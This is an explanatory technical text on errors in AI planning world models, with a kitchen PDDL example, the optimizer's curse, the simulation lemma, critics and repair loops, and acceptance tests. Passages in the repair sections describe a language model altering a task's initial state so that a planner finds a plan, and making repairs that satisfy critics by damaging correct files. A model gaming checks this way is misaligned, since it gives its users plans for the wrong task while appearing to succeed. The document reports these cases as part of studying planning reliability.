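Without (clear ?x), the model allows the robot to lift the plate while the cup is on it. VAL would accept the three-action plan, because it checks plans against the same faulty model. In the real kitchen, the cup slides off or goes into the microwave with the plate. The correct five-action plans are valid in the faulty model, but a planner that looks for the shortest plan won't return them. GPT-4 left out the same condition when it wrote "pick-up" for Guan and colleagues' household robot.

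It is easy to add the extra precondition by mistake, by confusing ?x with ?y. It requires the object under an item to be clear before the robot can remove the item. The plate isn't clear while the cup is on it, so the robot can neither take the cup off nor lift the plate. No action is possible in the initial state, so the planner examines only that state and reports that the task has no solution.

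Other surplus preconditions only hide a better plan. Suppose "heat" also required (clear ?x), and the plate started in the microwave with the cup on top. Under the correct model, the robot could press the button straight away, but under the faulty one it would first have to take the cup off and put it down. Nothing in the planner's output would show that these steps were unnecessary.

If the "pick-up" action doesn't delete (on ?x ?y), the plate's old location stays in the model's state after the robot moves the plate. Once the plate is in the microwave, the state also lists it as on the counter. Heating it then satisfies the goal of a heated plate on the counter in the model, so the plan stops two actions early and leaves the plate in the microwave.

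In the last row, every rule in the model is correct, but its five predicates can't distinguish a cup with a metal rim from a plain one. The planner may therefore return the plan that microwaves the cup with the metal rim. To rule that plan out, someone has to realize that metal matters and add a predicate for it, such as (metal ?x).

### Permissive and restrictive errors

An action model can also have missing or extra add effects, and extra delete effects. When preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, as in the kitchen example, all these errors in actions fall into two groups.

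| | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | missing | surplus |
| Add effects | surplus | missing |
| Delete effects | missing | surplus |

Suppose the same sequence of actions is followed in both the correct and the faulty model. If the errors are permissive, the faulty model's state always contains every fact in the correct state, and perhaps some false ones. Every plan that really works is therefore still valid in the faulty model, but so are some plans that don't work. If the errors are restrictive, the faulty model's state contains only facts that are also in the correct state, and the faulty model's preconditions are at least as strict. Every plan it allows therefore works, but it may rule out others that would also work.

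A model with only restrictive errors thus never produces a bad plan, and a model with only permissive errors never makes a solvable task look unsolvable. An extracted model is likely to have both kinds of error, and then neither guarantee holds. The argument also fails if a precondition requires a fact to be false, such as "the door is not open", because a fact that the model wrongly keeps as true can then block an action.

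Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, measured how often small omissions stop a planner from finding any plan. They deleted random terms from the preconditions and effects of correct PDDL domains for 15 environments. The planner found no plan in 14% of cases on average with one term missing, and in about 30% with three missing. Removing a precondition or delete effect usually makes a plan easier to find, so most of these failures probably came from missing add effects. For example, a "move" action might no longer record where the robot arrives.

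These figures understate the harm because they don't count cases where the planner returned a plan that wouldn't work. Failed searches at least show that something may be wrong, but as Mahdavi and colleagues point out, they don't show where the fault is. The planner also gives the same output when a task really is impossible.

### Errors that execution reveals and errors it doesn't

A missing precondition usually shows up as soon as the robot attempts the action, and so do some missing delete effects. If "pick-up" didn't delete (hand-empty), the planner would have the robot lift the plate while still holding the cup, and the gripper would fail at the second pick-up.

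The missing delete effect in the table is a *silent* error. All five actions work as planned, and according to the model the plate is on the counter. The error is discovered only if a person or a camera checks where the plate actually is.

Surplus preconditions are even harder to detect by running plans, because the planner never includes the forbidden action and the robot never tries it, so nobody sees that it would have worked. When a predicate is missing, a person may well notice sparks in the microwave, but a program that compares the predicted facts with the observed ones will find no mismatch, since the plate is in the microwave and hot, as predicted.

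Song and Cai found that a language model acting as its own world model can complete tasks despite making many wrong predictions. GPT-4o-mini worked through tasks such as allocating resources and recovering from failures. At each step, it chose an action and predicted the resulting status of every item in the task, such as "active" or "completed". It succeeded at every task, yet 17.6% of its predicted statuses were wrong. In a separate test of finding paths through a database of linked facts, it succeeded 83.3% of the time even though 88.8% of its predictions were wrong.

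One likely reason is that the agent received the real state before each new decision, so its errors didn't compound. A success rate measured this way is weak evidence of whether the same predictions could support a longer search. In a simulator calibrated to GPT-4o-mini, the share of steps with a wrong prediction or an invalid action rose from 24% at the first step to 39% at the tenth. All of these results come from benchmarks, so they don't measure how often silent errors cause harm in deployed robots or software.

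### Why search favours flattering errors

A planner picks the plan its model rates highest, and a plan is more likely to be rated highest if the model overestimates it. The chosen plan therefore tends to turn out worse than predicted, even if the model overestimates plans as often as it underestimates them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines this effect in business decisions, where analysts rank options by estimated value, and it applies equally to plans.

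Suppose a planner compares ten plans, each with a true success rate of 0.80. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. According to Smith and Winkler, the highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. The best-looking plan therefore appears to succeed about

0.80 + 1.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.88

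of the time. It looks worse than it really is only if all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The effect grows slowly with the number of plans. With two plans, the excess is 0.56 standard deviations. With 1,000, it is about 3.2, and the best plan appears to succeed 96% of the time.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't require the plans to be equally good or the errors to be normally distributed. Let A be the plan with the highest estimate and B the plan that is really best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so the model overestimates A by at least as much as it overestimates B. The error for B is zero on average, because which plan is really best doesn't depend on the estimates. The model therefore can't underestimate A on average.

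In the example with ten plans, the planner's choice does no harm in itself, since all the plans are equally good. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) makes the general point that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic, while the decision itself may be fine. But an optimistic estimate can lead to a bad decision about whether to act at all. Suppose an engineer lets the robot proceed only if the estimated success rate is at least 0.85. A single plan with a true rate of 0.80 passes 16% of the time, but the best-looking of ten such plans passes 82%.

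A planner also makes worse choices when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose one plan succeeds 80% of the time, and the model's estimate of that rate has a standard deviation of 0.01. Another plan succeeds 75% of the time, but it uses an unusual appliance, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10. The worse plan will get the higher estimate in about 31% of cases.

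Independent errors are close to a worst case for this kind of selection. Plans from the same world model share many actions, so their errors will often be similar. If the model's predictions about the microwave are too optimistic and all ten plans use the microwave, every estimate is too high by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. Smith and Winkler expect such positive correlation to reduce the disappointment that comes from selection, but it doesn't correct the error that all the plans share.

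The kitchen planner doesn't estimate probabilities, but it selects in the same way. The missing (clear ?x) creates a three-action shortcut, so a planner that minimizes the number of actions will always take it. The same kind of error in an action that offered no shortcut might never affect a plan.

### A bound on the damage

A result from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, limits how far prediction errors can distort the value of a plan. It is called the *simulation lemma*, and it dates from work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. It concerns a *policy*, a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. The version used here makes these assumptions:

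- the model and the real environment have the same states, actions and rewards, and every reward is between 0 and 1;
- rewards count for less the later they come, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by gᵗ, where the discount g is below 1;
- for every state and action, the predicted and real probabilities of the next state differ by at most e in *total variation*, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states;
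- the agent follows the same fixed policy in both.

The value V of the policy is its expected total of discounted rewards. Its real value and the value V̂ that the model predicts then satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ g·e / (1 − g)²

The proof is short. Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. At each step, the model puts at most e of the probability on the wrong next states. Each wrong state can change the value by at most 1/(1 − g), which is the value of receiving a reward of 1 forever. From the next state on, the remaining difference is at most D. Both terms arise one step later, so g multiplies both:

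D ≤ g·e/(1 − g) + g·D

Solving for D gives the bound.

With an error of one percentage point per step (e = 0.01) and a discount factor of g = 0.95, the predicted value can be wrong by up to 3.8, almost a fifth of the highest possible value of 20.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) showed that this calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. They derived the smallest bound that holds in every case, which is 3.2 for these numbers. For example, suppose a kitchen robot earns a reward of 1 per step until a fuse blows, and nothing afterwards. The real fuse blows with probability 0.01 at each step, but in the model it never does. The model predicts a value of 20, while the real value is 16.8, so the error equals the bound of 3.2.

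The bound applies to any fixed policy, including one that a planner found by searching the model. That policy may also be worse than the best policy for the real environment, but Lobel and Parr show that the difference is at most twice the bound, or 6.4 in this example.

Requiring an error of at most e in *every* state is much stronger than requiring a low average error on test data. Suppose a model is perfect in 99 states and completely wrong in one, where it predicts that the robot can stay and earn 1 per step. In reality, the robot gets a single reward of 1 there and then falls into a dead end. The error averaged over the states is only 0.01, but a planner that finds no better source of reward will send the robot to that state. The model's predicted value from that state on is 20, but the robot will get 1.

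A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the worst error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, so errors elsewhere don't count. This doesn't justify relying on an average error from recordings of random play, because the planner may visit quite different states. That difference is also one reason a test can miss a rare rule that decides the outcome.

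*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a tighter analysis won't help much more, so improvements have to come from changing the simulator's training objective.

The lemma is of little use for PDDL domains and deterministic programs. Such a model predicts exactly one next state, so in a deterministic world each prediction is either right, with an error of 0, or wrong, with an error of 1. A single wrong transition makes e equal to 1, and the bound then exceeds the highest possible value. The lemma also doesn't apply to the cup with the metal rim, because it assumes the model and the world have the same states.

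### Lookahead that did worse than no model

An experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* shows how much a bad world model can hurt a planner's results. It used the simulated software team, which can ship features, fix bugs or clean up its code. The score after 12 steps was the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the "debt" from untidy code. At each step, the planner used its world model to try every sequence of actions a few steps ahead, then carried out the first action of the best sequence in the simulation itself.

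| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looking three steps ahead with the true rules | 7.5 |
| Looking three steps ahead with a verified program | 7.5 |
| A simple rule of thumb, without a model | 5.0 |
| At random | 3.8 |
| Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 |

The program matched the true rules exactly, which the framework's checks don't guarantee, so the agent got the same score with it as with the true rules. The agent did worse planning with the language model's predictions than choosing at random. The paper reports that the lookahead steered it away from productive actions entirely.

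When the software couldn't read the language model's reply as a state, it assumed that the action had changed nothing. The score of 0.0 therefore reflects both wrong predictions and badly formatted replies, and the experiment didn't record how common each was. Either way, according to the paper, planning with an unverified model was worse than not planning. That is true of this system, but if most replies were unreadable, the result is weak evidence about what the language model knew.

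The comparison is also uneven, because the language model was so slow that the planner could look only two steps ahead, and the paper gives no score for a correct model at that depth. The language model was also small, and the test used a single simple environment.

Another comparison in the same paper avoids the formatting problem by testing five conventional models trained on 10,000 recorded transitions. Planning with the verified program again scored 7.5. A neural network predicted 70% of test transitions exactly, but planning with it scored −2.6. A linear model predicted 46% exactly, and planning with it scored −7.4. The paper attributes such failures to lookahead that drives the agent into states the model never saw in training.

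The other three trained models scored between 5.6 and 5.7, so planning with an imperfect model isn't always harmful. One of them predicted 75% of test transitions exactly, only five percentage points more than the neural network, but scored more than eight points higher.

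## Correcting a world model with critics and people

Most faults in a world model are easy to repair once found. Adding a missing (clear ?x) to the kitchen's "pick-up" action takes a few seconds, but noticing that it is missing is harder. Each kind of critic can reveal only some faults.

The table shows the results of four automatic checks on five faulty versions of the kitchen model. The planner searches the faulty model for a plan. The validator uses the faulty model to check a plan that works in the real kitchen. In the last column, a robot tries random actions, and a program compares which action sequences the kitchen and the model each allow.

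| Fault in the model | Syntax checker | Planner | Validator with a working plan | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pick-up" doesn't require (clear ?x) | no | no | no | yes |
| "pick-up" also requires (clear ?y) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "pick-up" doesn't delete (on ?x ?y) | no | no | no | yes |
| "heat" doesn't add (heated ?x) | no | yes | yes | no |
| no predicate for metal | no | no | no | no |

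The planner doesn't reveal the first and third faults, because it reveals a fault only when it fails to find a plan, and these faults make plans easier to find. The validator doesn't reveal them either, because a model with only permissive errors accepts every plan that really works. Random actions don't reveal the fault in "heat", because no action depends on whether an item is hot, so the kitchen and the model allow exactly the same sequences of actions. Only someone who knows what metal does in a microwave can find the last fault.

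### Syntax checkers, planners and validators

A syntax checker finds errors such as unbalanced brackets, undeclared predicates and arguments of the wrong type. In the household domain built by Guan and colleagues, for example, the checker reported that the second argument of "object-on" should be a piece of furniture or an appliance, but GPT-4 had supplied an ordinary household object. GPT-4 then found and replaced the faulty line. These repairs are reliable but fix few of the errors in GPT-4's drafts, nearly all of which were factual.

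A planner can show that a well-formed file is unusable. In a Logistics example from *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, a language model correctly lists the package, truck, starting point and destination, but omits the fact that a road connects the two places. The file parses, but the truck can't move. The paper's system turns the output of the planner and validator into instructions for small edits and allows up to five rounds of repair.

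Repair with planner feedback added very little in that system. Before fine-tuning, 9.7% of the well-formed task files written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a solution. Fine-tuning raised the share to 80.1%, and repair then raised it to 80.7%.

Repairs meant only to make a problem solvable can also go wrong. If a planner finds no way to warm the plate, a language model can make the problem solvable by changing the initial state so that the cup starts on the counter. The planner then finds a plan, but for a different task from the real one.

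### Trying actions in both the model and the environment

Because a failed search gives little information, Mahdavi and colleagues use a score that can improve gradually as repairs make the model more accurate. They assume that the system has the names of the objects and actions but not the environment's rules, and that the environment reports whether an attempted action is possible and whether a plan has reached its goal.

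The score compares *exploration walks*, which are random sequences of actions. At each step, every action that is possible at that point is equally likely. The system draws some walks from the environment and tests them in the model, then draws others from the model and tests them in the environment. Let m₁ be the share of the environment's walks that the model allows, and m₂ the share of the model's walks that the environment allows, both averaged over walks of one to ten steps. The score is their harmonic mean:

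score = 2 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

A low m₁ means the model is too restrictive, and a low m₂ means it is too permissive. A model with no preconditions allows everything, so its m₁ is 1. The ordinary average of m₁ and m₂ would therefore be at least 0.5, but the harmonic mean is close to zero whenever m₂ is.

Suppose "pick-up" doesn't require (clear ?x). The model allows everything that is possible in the kitchen, so m₁ = 1. A walk drawn from the model begins by lifting either the cup or the plate, and lifting the plate fails in the kitchen. Once the cup is off the plate, the model allows exactly the actions that are possible in the kitchen, so m₂ = 1/2. The score is 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67.

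In the full method, GPT-4 writes five versions of the task file. For each one, it writes ten versions of the domain, and the system keeps the version with the highest score. GPT-4 then receives a walk that ends with a failed action, along with a description of the environment's state at that point, and writes ten new versions. After four rounds, the system returns the domain and task file that agree best with the environment.

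Mahdavi and colleagues tested this on ten domains with ten tasks each and reported the best of four runs. The method solved 66% of tasks, and 34% with a single candidate at each stage instead of five and ten. GPT-4 solved 29% when it planned directly with step-by-step reasoning. To reduce the effect of memorization, the researchers included a modified version of a familiar domain among the ten, and the method solved 70% of its tasks.

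All these results are the best of four runs, so they overstate typical performance, and individual results seem to depend heavily on luck. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, the method solved 90% of tasks, but a variant that also generated extra domain proposals solved none.

A high score also doesn't guarantee working plans. In Childsnack and in Barman, a domain about mixing cocktails, the score reached a perfect 1.00, yet the system solved no tasks. Either the fault in the kitchen's "heat" action or a mistranslated goal would produce this pattern, because the score measures only whether actions are possible. In the Movie domain, however, the single-candidate version solved every task despite a score of 0.07. A plan can work if only the actions in it are right, while random walks test all the actions.

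The experiments used only simulated PDDL environments, where a failed action does no harm. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to physical robots with accurate enough perception and control. But to draw walks from an environment, the system has to find out which actions are possible at every step, and a robot doing this in a real kitchen would soon cause damage. In practice, the method needs a simulator, and the extracted model can be only as accurate as that simulator.

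### Working plans and landmarks

In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Oblinsky and colleagues (2026) get feedback from five sample problems, with up to two correct plans for each, so they don't need an environment that can test any sequence of actions. VAL checks these plans against the draft domain. When it rejects one, the language model receives a message about the action that wasn't possible or the part of the goal that the plan didn't reach.

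Oswald and colleagues also use *landmarks*, which are things every successful plan must include. A landmark can be a fact that must become true at some point, but theirs are sets of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan. In the kitchen, every plan that warms the plate must include picking up the cup. If the draft doesn't require (clear ?x), a planner will return the three-action plan that never touches the cup. The landmark check then reports that the plan must include picking up the cup.

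The two kinds of feedback reveal opposite errors in the draft. If VAL rejects a correct plan, the draft is too restrictive somewhere, and if a plan made from the draft misses a landmark, the draft allows something that doesn't work.

A draft often produces several messages at once, and the order in which the language model sees them may affect the result. The simpler procedure picks one message at random each time. The other is a tree search, similar to the one that Lehrach and colleagues used for programs. It tries up to ten messages on a draft, each leading to a new draft. It then continues from the most promising draft, judged by how many correct plans it still rejects and how many repairs led to it. Both procedures stop after at most 15 steps.

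The table gives average scores over eight domains, some of them new, with 20 attempts per domain. The score is the average of the share of the correct domain's plans that work in the draft and the share of the draft's plans that work in the correct domain.

| Feedback | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Landmarks, random message | 71% | 61% | 48% |
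| Landmarks, search | 72% | 61% | 51% |
| Plans, random message | 64% | 58% | 47% |
| Plans, search | 68% | 65% | 46% |
| Both, random message | 67% | 61% | 45% |
| Both, search | 71% | 66% | 48% |

Feedback helped the two GPT-5 models considerably and DeepSeek-Chat only slightly. Using both kinds of feedback together made little difference, even though they reveal opposite errors. This may be partly because the search stops as soon as the draft accepts all the correct plans. A draft whose only fault is being too permissive meets this condition at once, even if its plans still miss landmarks. With landmark feedback, GPT-5 mini produced 27 perfect domains in 160 attempts when it used search and 35 when it received random messages.

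With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5 mini produced a perfect domain in only 34 of 160 attempts, compared with 17 of 160 without feedback. The 34 included at least one success for each of the eight domains, which is the result Oswald and colleagues emphasize. Someone who doesn't already have the correct domain would struggle to tell which attempts succeeded.

The landmarks also came from the correct domain model, which nobody has for a new kitchen. Oswald and colleagues hope that landmarks will make the approach easier for non-experts. This seems plausible, because a user who can't write a precondition may still be able to say that the cup has to come off first.

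### What self-consistency measures

*LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, 2026), a short demonstration paper, combines most of these critics in one system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a domain from an English description and checks whether it covers what the task requires. A program then passes the domain's exact types and predicates to the step that writes the task file, so the language model can't invent new ones there.

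Before planning, another check looks for preconditions that no action can satisfy, actions that can never happen and goals that no action achieves. This would catch the fault in the kitchen's "heat" action without running a planner. A planner and VAL provide more error messages, and the prompts forbid the language model from changing the initial state to make the task easier. Finally, the system runs its plans in a simulator that uses the correct domain, and the language model uses any failures to revise the PDDL.

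On 140 problems in seven familiar domains, the system scored 100% for *self-consistency*: VAL accepted its plans when checking them against the domain and task files the system had written. Only 73% of the plans ran successfully in the simulator, with 90% succeeding in Blocksworld, 45% in Tyreworld and 35% in Storage. Self-consistency tests whether the files fit together and whether the plans are valid under them, so a model that describes the world wrongly, for example by letting plates float, could still score 100%.

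Musumeci and colleagues also report that no plan from any competing method ran in the simulator. This is hard to believe, because one competitor, LLM+P, received the correct domain, so most of its plans should have worked. The others included direct planning by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A mismatch between the names in the plans and the names in the simulator seems a more likely cause than faulty planning in every case. The 73% is better evidence because it comes from comparing two measurements of the same system.

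*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* found a similar gap for task files, with the domain already given. GPT-4.1 mini wrote each file and could try to repair it up to twice. The system accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL accepted, and passed review by a language model critic. When GPT-4.1 mini was given one worked example, the system accepted 73% of files for problems involving time or numbers, but only 7% matched the reference file. A file can describe the same task without matching the reference, so the real error rate is probably well below 93%.

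Repair sometimes moved files further from the reference. In three domains, including Logistics, the share of accepted files rose from 40% to 42%, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%. Some of these repairs probably satisfied the critics by damaging a correct file.

### Language models as critics of their own work

Of the critics that can catch mistakes about stacked plates and metal cups, a language model is the easiest to use. But if it left out the cup when it wrote "pick-up", it may well miss the omission when it checks the result.

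In 2024, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati tested GPT-4 as a critic of its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems. Its performance fell sharply when it criticized and revised its own answers, and rose when a sound external program checked them. Much of the improvement remained when the program only marked answers wrong and GPT-4 tried again, so the content of the criticism mattered less than reliably rejecting wrong answers.

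Those experiments concerned solutions to problems rather than world models. *LLMs for AI planning* (2024), a study from the University of Stuttgart, tested whether GPT-4 could find and repair errors in PDDL domains. GPT-4 handled some types of error, but not reliably, and it struggled most with errors that involve several parts of a domain. The domains became only marginally more accurate, and the study concludes that the method needs considerable human supervision.

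In a small audit that measured the critic in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* more directly, people read 24 task files and judged whether each matched its English description.

| | Critic accepted | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| File matched the description | 9 | 8 |
| File didn't match | 3 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the people in 13 cases, barely better than chance. It accepted about half of the correct files and almost half of the incorrect ones. The sample is small, and the critic was GPT-4.1 mini, which is far from the best model available now.

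Current reasoning models probably check their own work much better. They do this as they reason, which may be one cause of their large gains in planning. But the paper also repeated its main experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with much the same result. The system often accepted their files, but agreement with the reference varied more, especially for problems involving time and numbers.

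How a system uses the critic probably matters too. PDDLCoder's reviewer judges plans rather than PDDL, so it doesn't have to work out what a set of preconditions implies.

### Corrections by experts

People can supply facts that no file contains, such as what the robot's gripper can hold. In Guan and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4 first translates each action into English, using the descriptions it wrote for the predicates and parameters. A person reads the translation and objects to anything wrong. One objection was that an effect was missing, because nobody can pick up an item after it has been mashed. The system adds the objection to the conversation in which GPT-4 wrote the action, and GPT-4 revises the PDDL.

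GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors in its drafts after 59 feedback messages. Of the three extra messages, one repeated an objection that GPT-4 hadn't addressed, and two pointed out new errors it had introduced during a repair. It handled objections worded in various ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't correct all of these errors and sometimes added new ones.

This is good evidence that a language model can make a correction that someone has already worked out. It is much weaker evidence about finding errors, because the graduate students who identified them knew PDDL. Guan and colleagues left methods for helping users find errors out of scope, and they didn't test how many of the 56 errors someone would notice from the English translation alone.

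The translation can also hide an error. An English version of GPT-4's microwave action could repeat the comment "the microwave to use" and look correct, even though the PDDL didn't require the object to be a microwave.

### Can ordinary users check a model?

The best evidence on this question comes from a neighbouring field, where researchers write rules for robots in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. They often claim that people can easily interpret these rules. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

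They then ran a test with 62 adults, most of them from the general public and some from research groups that use formal logic. The participants saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win the game for blue. There were three possible answers:

- the rules are valid;
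- the rules are invalid because no plan can satisfy them;
- the rules are invalid because blue could follow them and still lose.

The opposing agents never moved. Each participant received instructions and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorers received an extra $25.

Participants judged 45% of cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33%, while always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid.

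The participants did lean towards "valid". They accepted valid rules more often than not, but did the same with rules that allowed blue to lose. Accepting a bad rule is the more dangerous mistake when checking a world model, because it means approving a faulty model. The participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28. Only 13 participants counted as familiar, and they were especially prone to overconfidence. Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. The difficulty may lie in working out what the rules allow rather than in reading the symbols. This casts doubt on methods that translate PDDL into English and rely on the reader to find the errors.

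The task was harder than checking one PDDL action because participants had to consider every plan the rules permitted. An earlier study that Siu and colleagues describe suggests that smaller questions are easier. Students in a formal specification course correctly interpreted 89% of individual symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Those students were learning the notation, so an ordinary user would probably do worse.

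*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to turn a user's request into rules in temporal logic, then translates the rules back into English and asks the user whether they are right. The user can also set how strictly each rule applies. A program called a model checker then tests GPT-4's plan against the rules and reports any violations to both the user and GPT-4. In one scenario, a family counsellor has to take relatives to a therapy session one at a time without leaving certain pairs alone together.

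Twelve people tried the system with different features switched on or off. They rated the plans as better when the model checker was available, and felt that they had more control and could see more of what the system was doing. These opinions don't measure how often participants noticed a mistranslated rule, and users who wrongly believe their rules are correct may feel just as much in control.

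VeriPlan's users also have an easier judgment to make than people checking a world model. The counsellor knows which relatives can't be alone together and only has to recognize a rule she stated herself. An action model includes conditions the user never mentioned and may never have thought about, such as (clear ?x). People may find errors in these conditions more easily by reading a plan than by reading a list of the conditions, since almost anyone would object to a plan in which a robot lifts a plate with a cup still on it.

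## Testing a world model before use

Once repairs to a world model end, the model must pass an *acceptance test* before the planner may use it. How much a pass means depends on the test's criteria for correctness.

### From valid syntax to agreement with the world

Researchers use "correct" in at least five senses. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, each with a version of the kitchen model that meets that standard but is still wrong.

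| The model is correct if | A kitchen model that passes and is still wrong |
|---|---|
| its file parses | "heat" doesn't make anything hot |
| a planner finds a plan with it | "pick-up" doesn't require (clear ?x) |
| its plans work in a correct reference model, and the reference model's plans work in it | "stack" has an error, but no tested plan uses it |
| it is equivalent to the reference model | the reference model has no predicate for metal |
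| it agrees with the world | none |

An engineer can check a model against the first two standards using only the model's own files. Checking the third and fourth also requires a trusted reference model, which an engineer with a new kitchen doesn't have.

Oswald and colleagues applied the third standard when they scored their repaired drafts. The score is called *heuristic domain equivalence*, or HDE. For each planning problem, a planner finds one set of plans with the reference domain and another with the draft, and VAL checks each set in the other domain:

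HDE = ½ × (share of the reference's plans that work in the draft + share of the draft's plans that work in the reference)

If the planner finds no plan with the draft, the second share counts as zero. The final score is the average over several problems, none of which the language model saw during repair.

Suppose the draft kitchen model omits (clear ?x), and each set contains the two shortest plans. Both five-action plans from the correct model are valid in the draft, so the first share is 1. The draft's two shortest plans both start by lifting the plate while the cup is on it, so the second share is 0 and the score is 0.5. As with the exploration walks, a low second share suggests that the draft is too permissive, and a low first share suggests that it is too restrictive. A score of 1 means only that the tested plans revealed no difference between the models.

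### Valid files that describe the wrong task

Equivalence is hard to test because one task has many correct descriptions. In a kitchen where the counter is always clear, the goals (heated plate) and (and (heated plate) (clear counter)) mean the same thing, but they would not match in a text comparison.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem for task files. It counts two tasks in the same domain as equivalent if renaming the objects of one turns its initial state and its set of goal states into those of the other. The program first adds to each goal every fact that must be true in every reachable goal state. It then turns each task into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact, and looks for an exact match between the two graphs. If the request leaves the choice of objects open, as in "build a tower of three blocks", the program accepts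 any choice.

The benchmark contains 145,918 descriptions, each paired with a task file, from three classic domains. When GPT-4o wrote the files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. For most of the solvable files, a planner would therefore have returned a valid plan for the wrong task.

These figures don't measure how well GPT-4o writes action models, because the benchmark supplies the domain. They also exaggerate how badly it misunderstood the descriptions. Two of the three domains don't use object types, but the language models kept adding them, probably because many published versions of those domains have them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

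The scores are also out of date. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) still gives 24.8% to 34.2% as the share of correct translations, but those are 2024 results for GPT-4o and a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. Newer models can do much better when the description is explicit. For example, Gemini 3 Flash perfectly translated problems with 100 blocks.

The gap between usable and correct files still exists in newer models, although *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* may overstate it because the paper uses a stricter comparison outside the three domains that Planetarium supports. That comparison requires the objects, initial facts, goal facts and any quantity to be minimized to match after renaming, so it would mark the kitchen goal with the redundant (clear counter) as wrong.

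### A program that passes its test and loses

The usual test for a code world model is whether it predicts every sampled transition correctly. The samples often come from the same random games used to repair the program. Aguilar Martín's preprint describes a program that can pass this test and still play badly.

The example is the chess variant in which the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive for 100 moves. This tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). According to the preprint, it decides about half of the games between competent players (tree searches that use the true rules). That figure must be too high, because only 43% of competent games in one of the preprint's own tests, and 27.5% in another, lasted 100 moves. Competent games still last that long several times as often as random ones.

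In the table, each player uses the same tree search against an opponent with the true rules. A draw counts as half a win.

| World model | Passed the acceptance test | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | not applicable | 49.5% |
| Handwritten program without the tie-break | whenever the sample misses the rule | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's programs, written without the tie-break | 9 of 20 | 34.5% |
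| GPT-5.4 mini's programs, written with all the rules | 20 of 20 | 47.1% |

The handwritten program gives the clearest comparison because it differs from the true game only in the missing rule. Over 2,400 games, the omission reduced its performance by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7). GPT-5.4 mini's nine accepted programs did even worse, perhaps because they contained other small errors.

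The test worked whenever the sample contained evidence of the rule. Ten of the 20 samples included a game decided by the tie-break, and every program tested on those samples failed. All nine accepted programs came from the other ten samples.

Measuring accuracy more thoroughly wouldn't have helped much. A program without the tie-break was right at least 98% of the time, even on the states its own planner visited. The states it got wrong could decide the game, but they were too few to lower the average much.

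Aguilar Martín designed this example to make the test fail, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. In an earlier experiment with three games and complete rules, 23 of 30 programs passed, and those 23 were almost exactly as accurate on the planner's states as on the random sample. Aguilar Martín also tried six possible extra rules for Connect Four and the chess variant. The four that strongly affected play each decided at least 12% of random games, so a sample of 40 games would almost certainly have included them.

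The failure occurs only when good play regularly leads to situations that random play seldom reaches. Household tasks may well be like this. A robot that chose its actions at random would hardly ever finish cooking a meal, but a planner would try to finish one every time.

### The chance of missing a rule

Suppose a rule matters in a share r of random games, and the test uses N independent games. Each game misses the rule with probability 1 − r, so the probability that all of them miss it is

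(1 − r)^N

For the tie-break, r = 0.0253. A sample of 40 games misses the tie-break about 36% of the time, and a sample of 200 misses it 0.6% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other rules.

| Share of random games in which the rule matters | 40 games | 200 games | 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2.53% (the tie-break) | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
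| 1% | 67% | 13% | under 0.1% |
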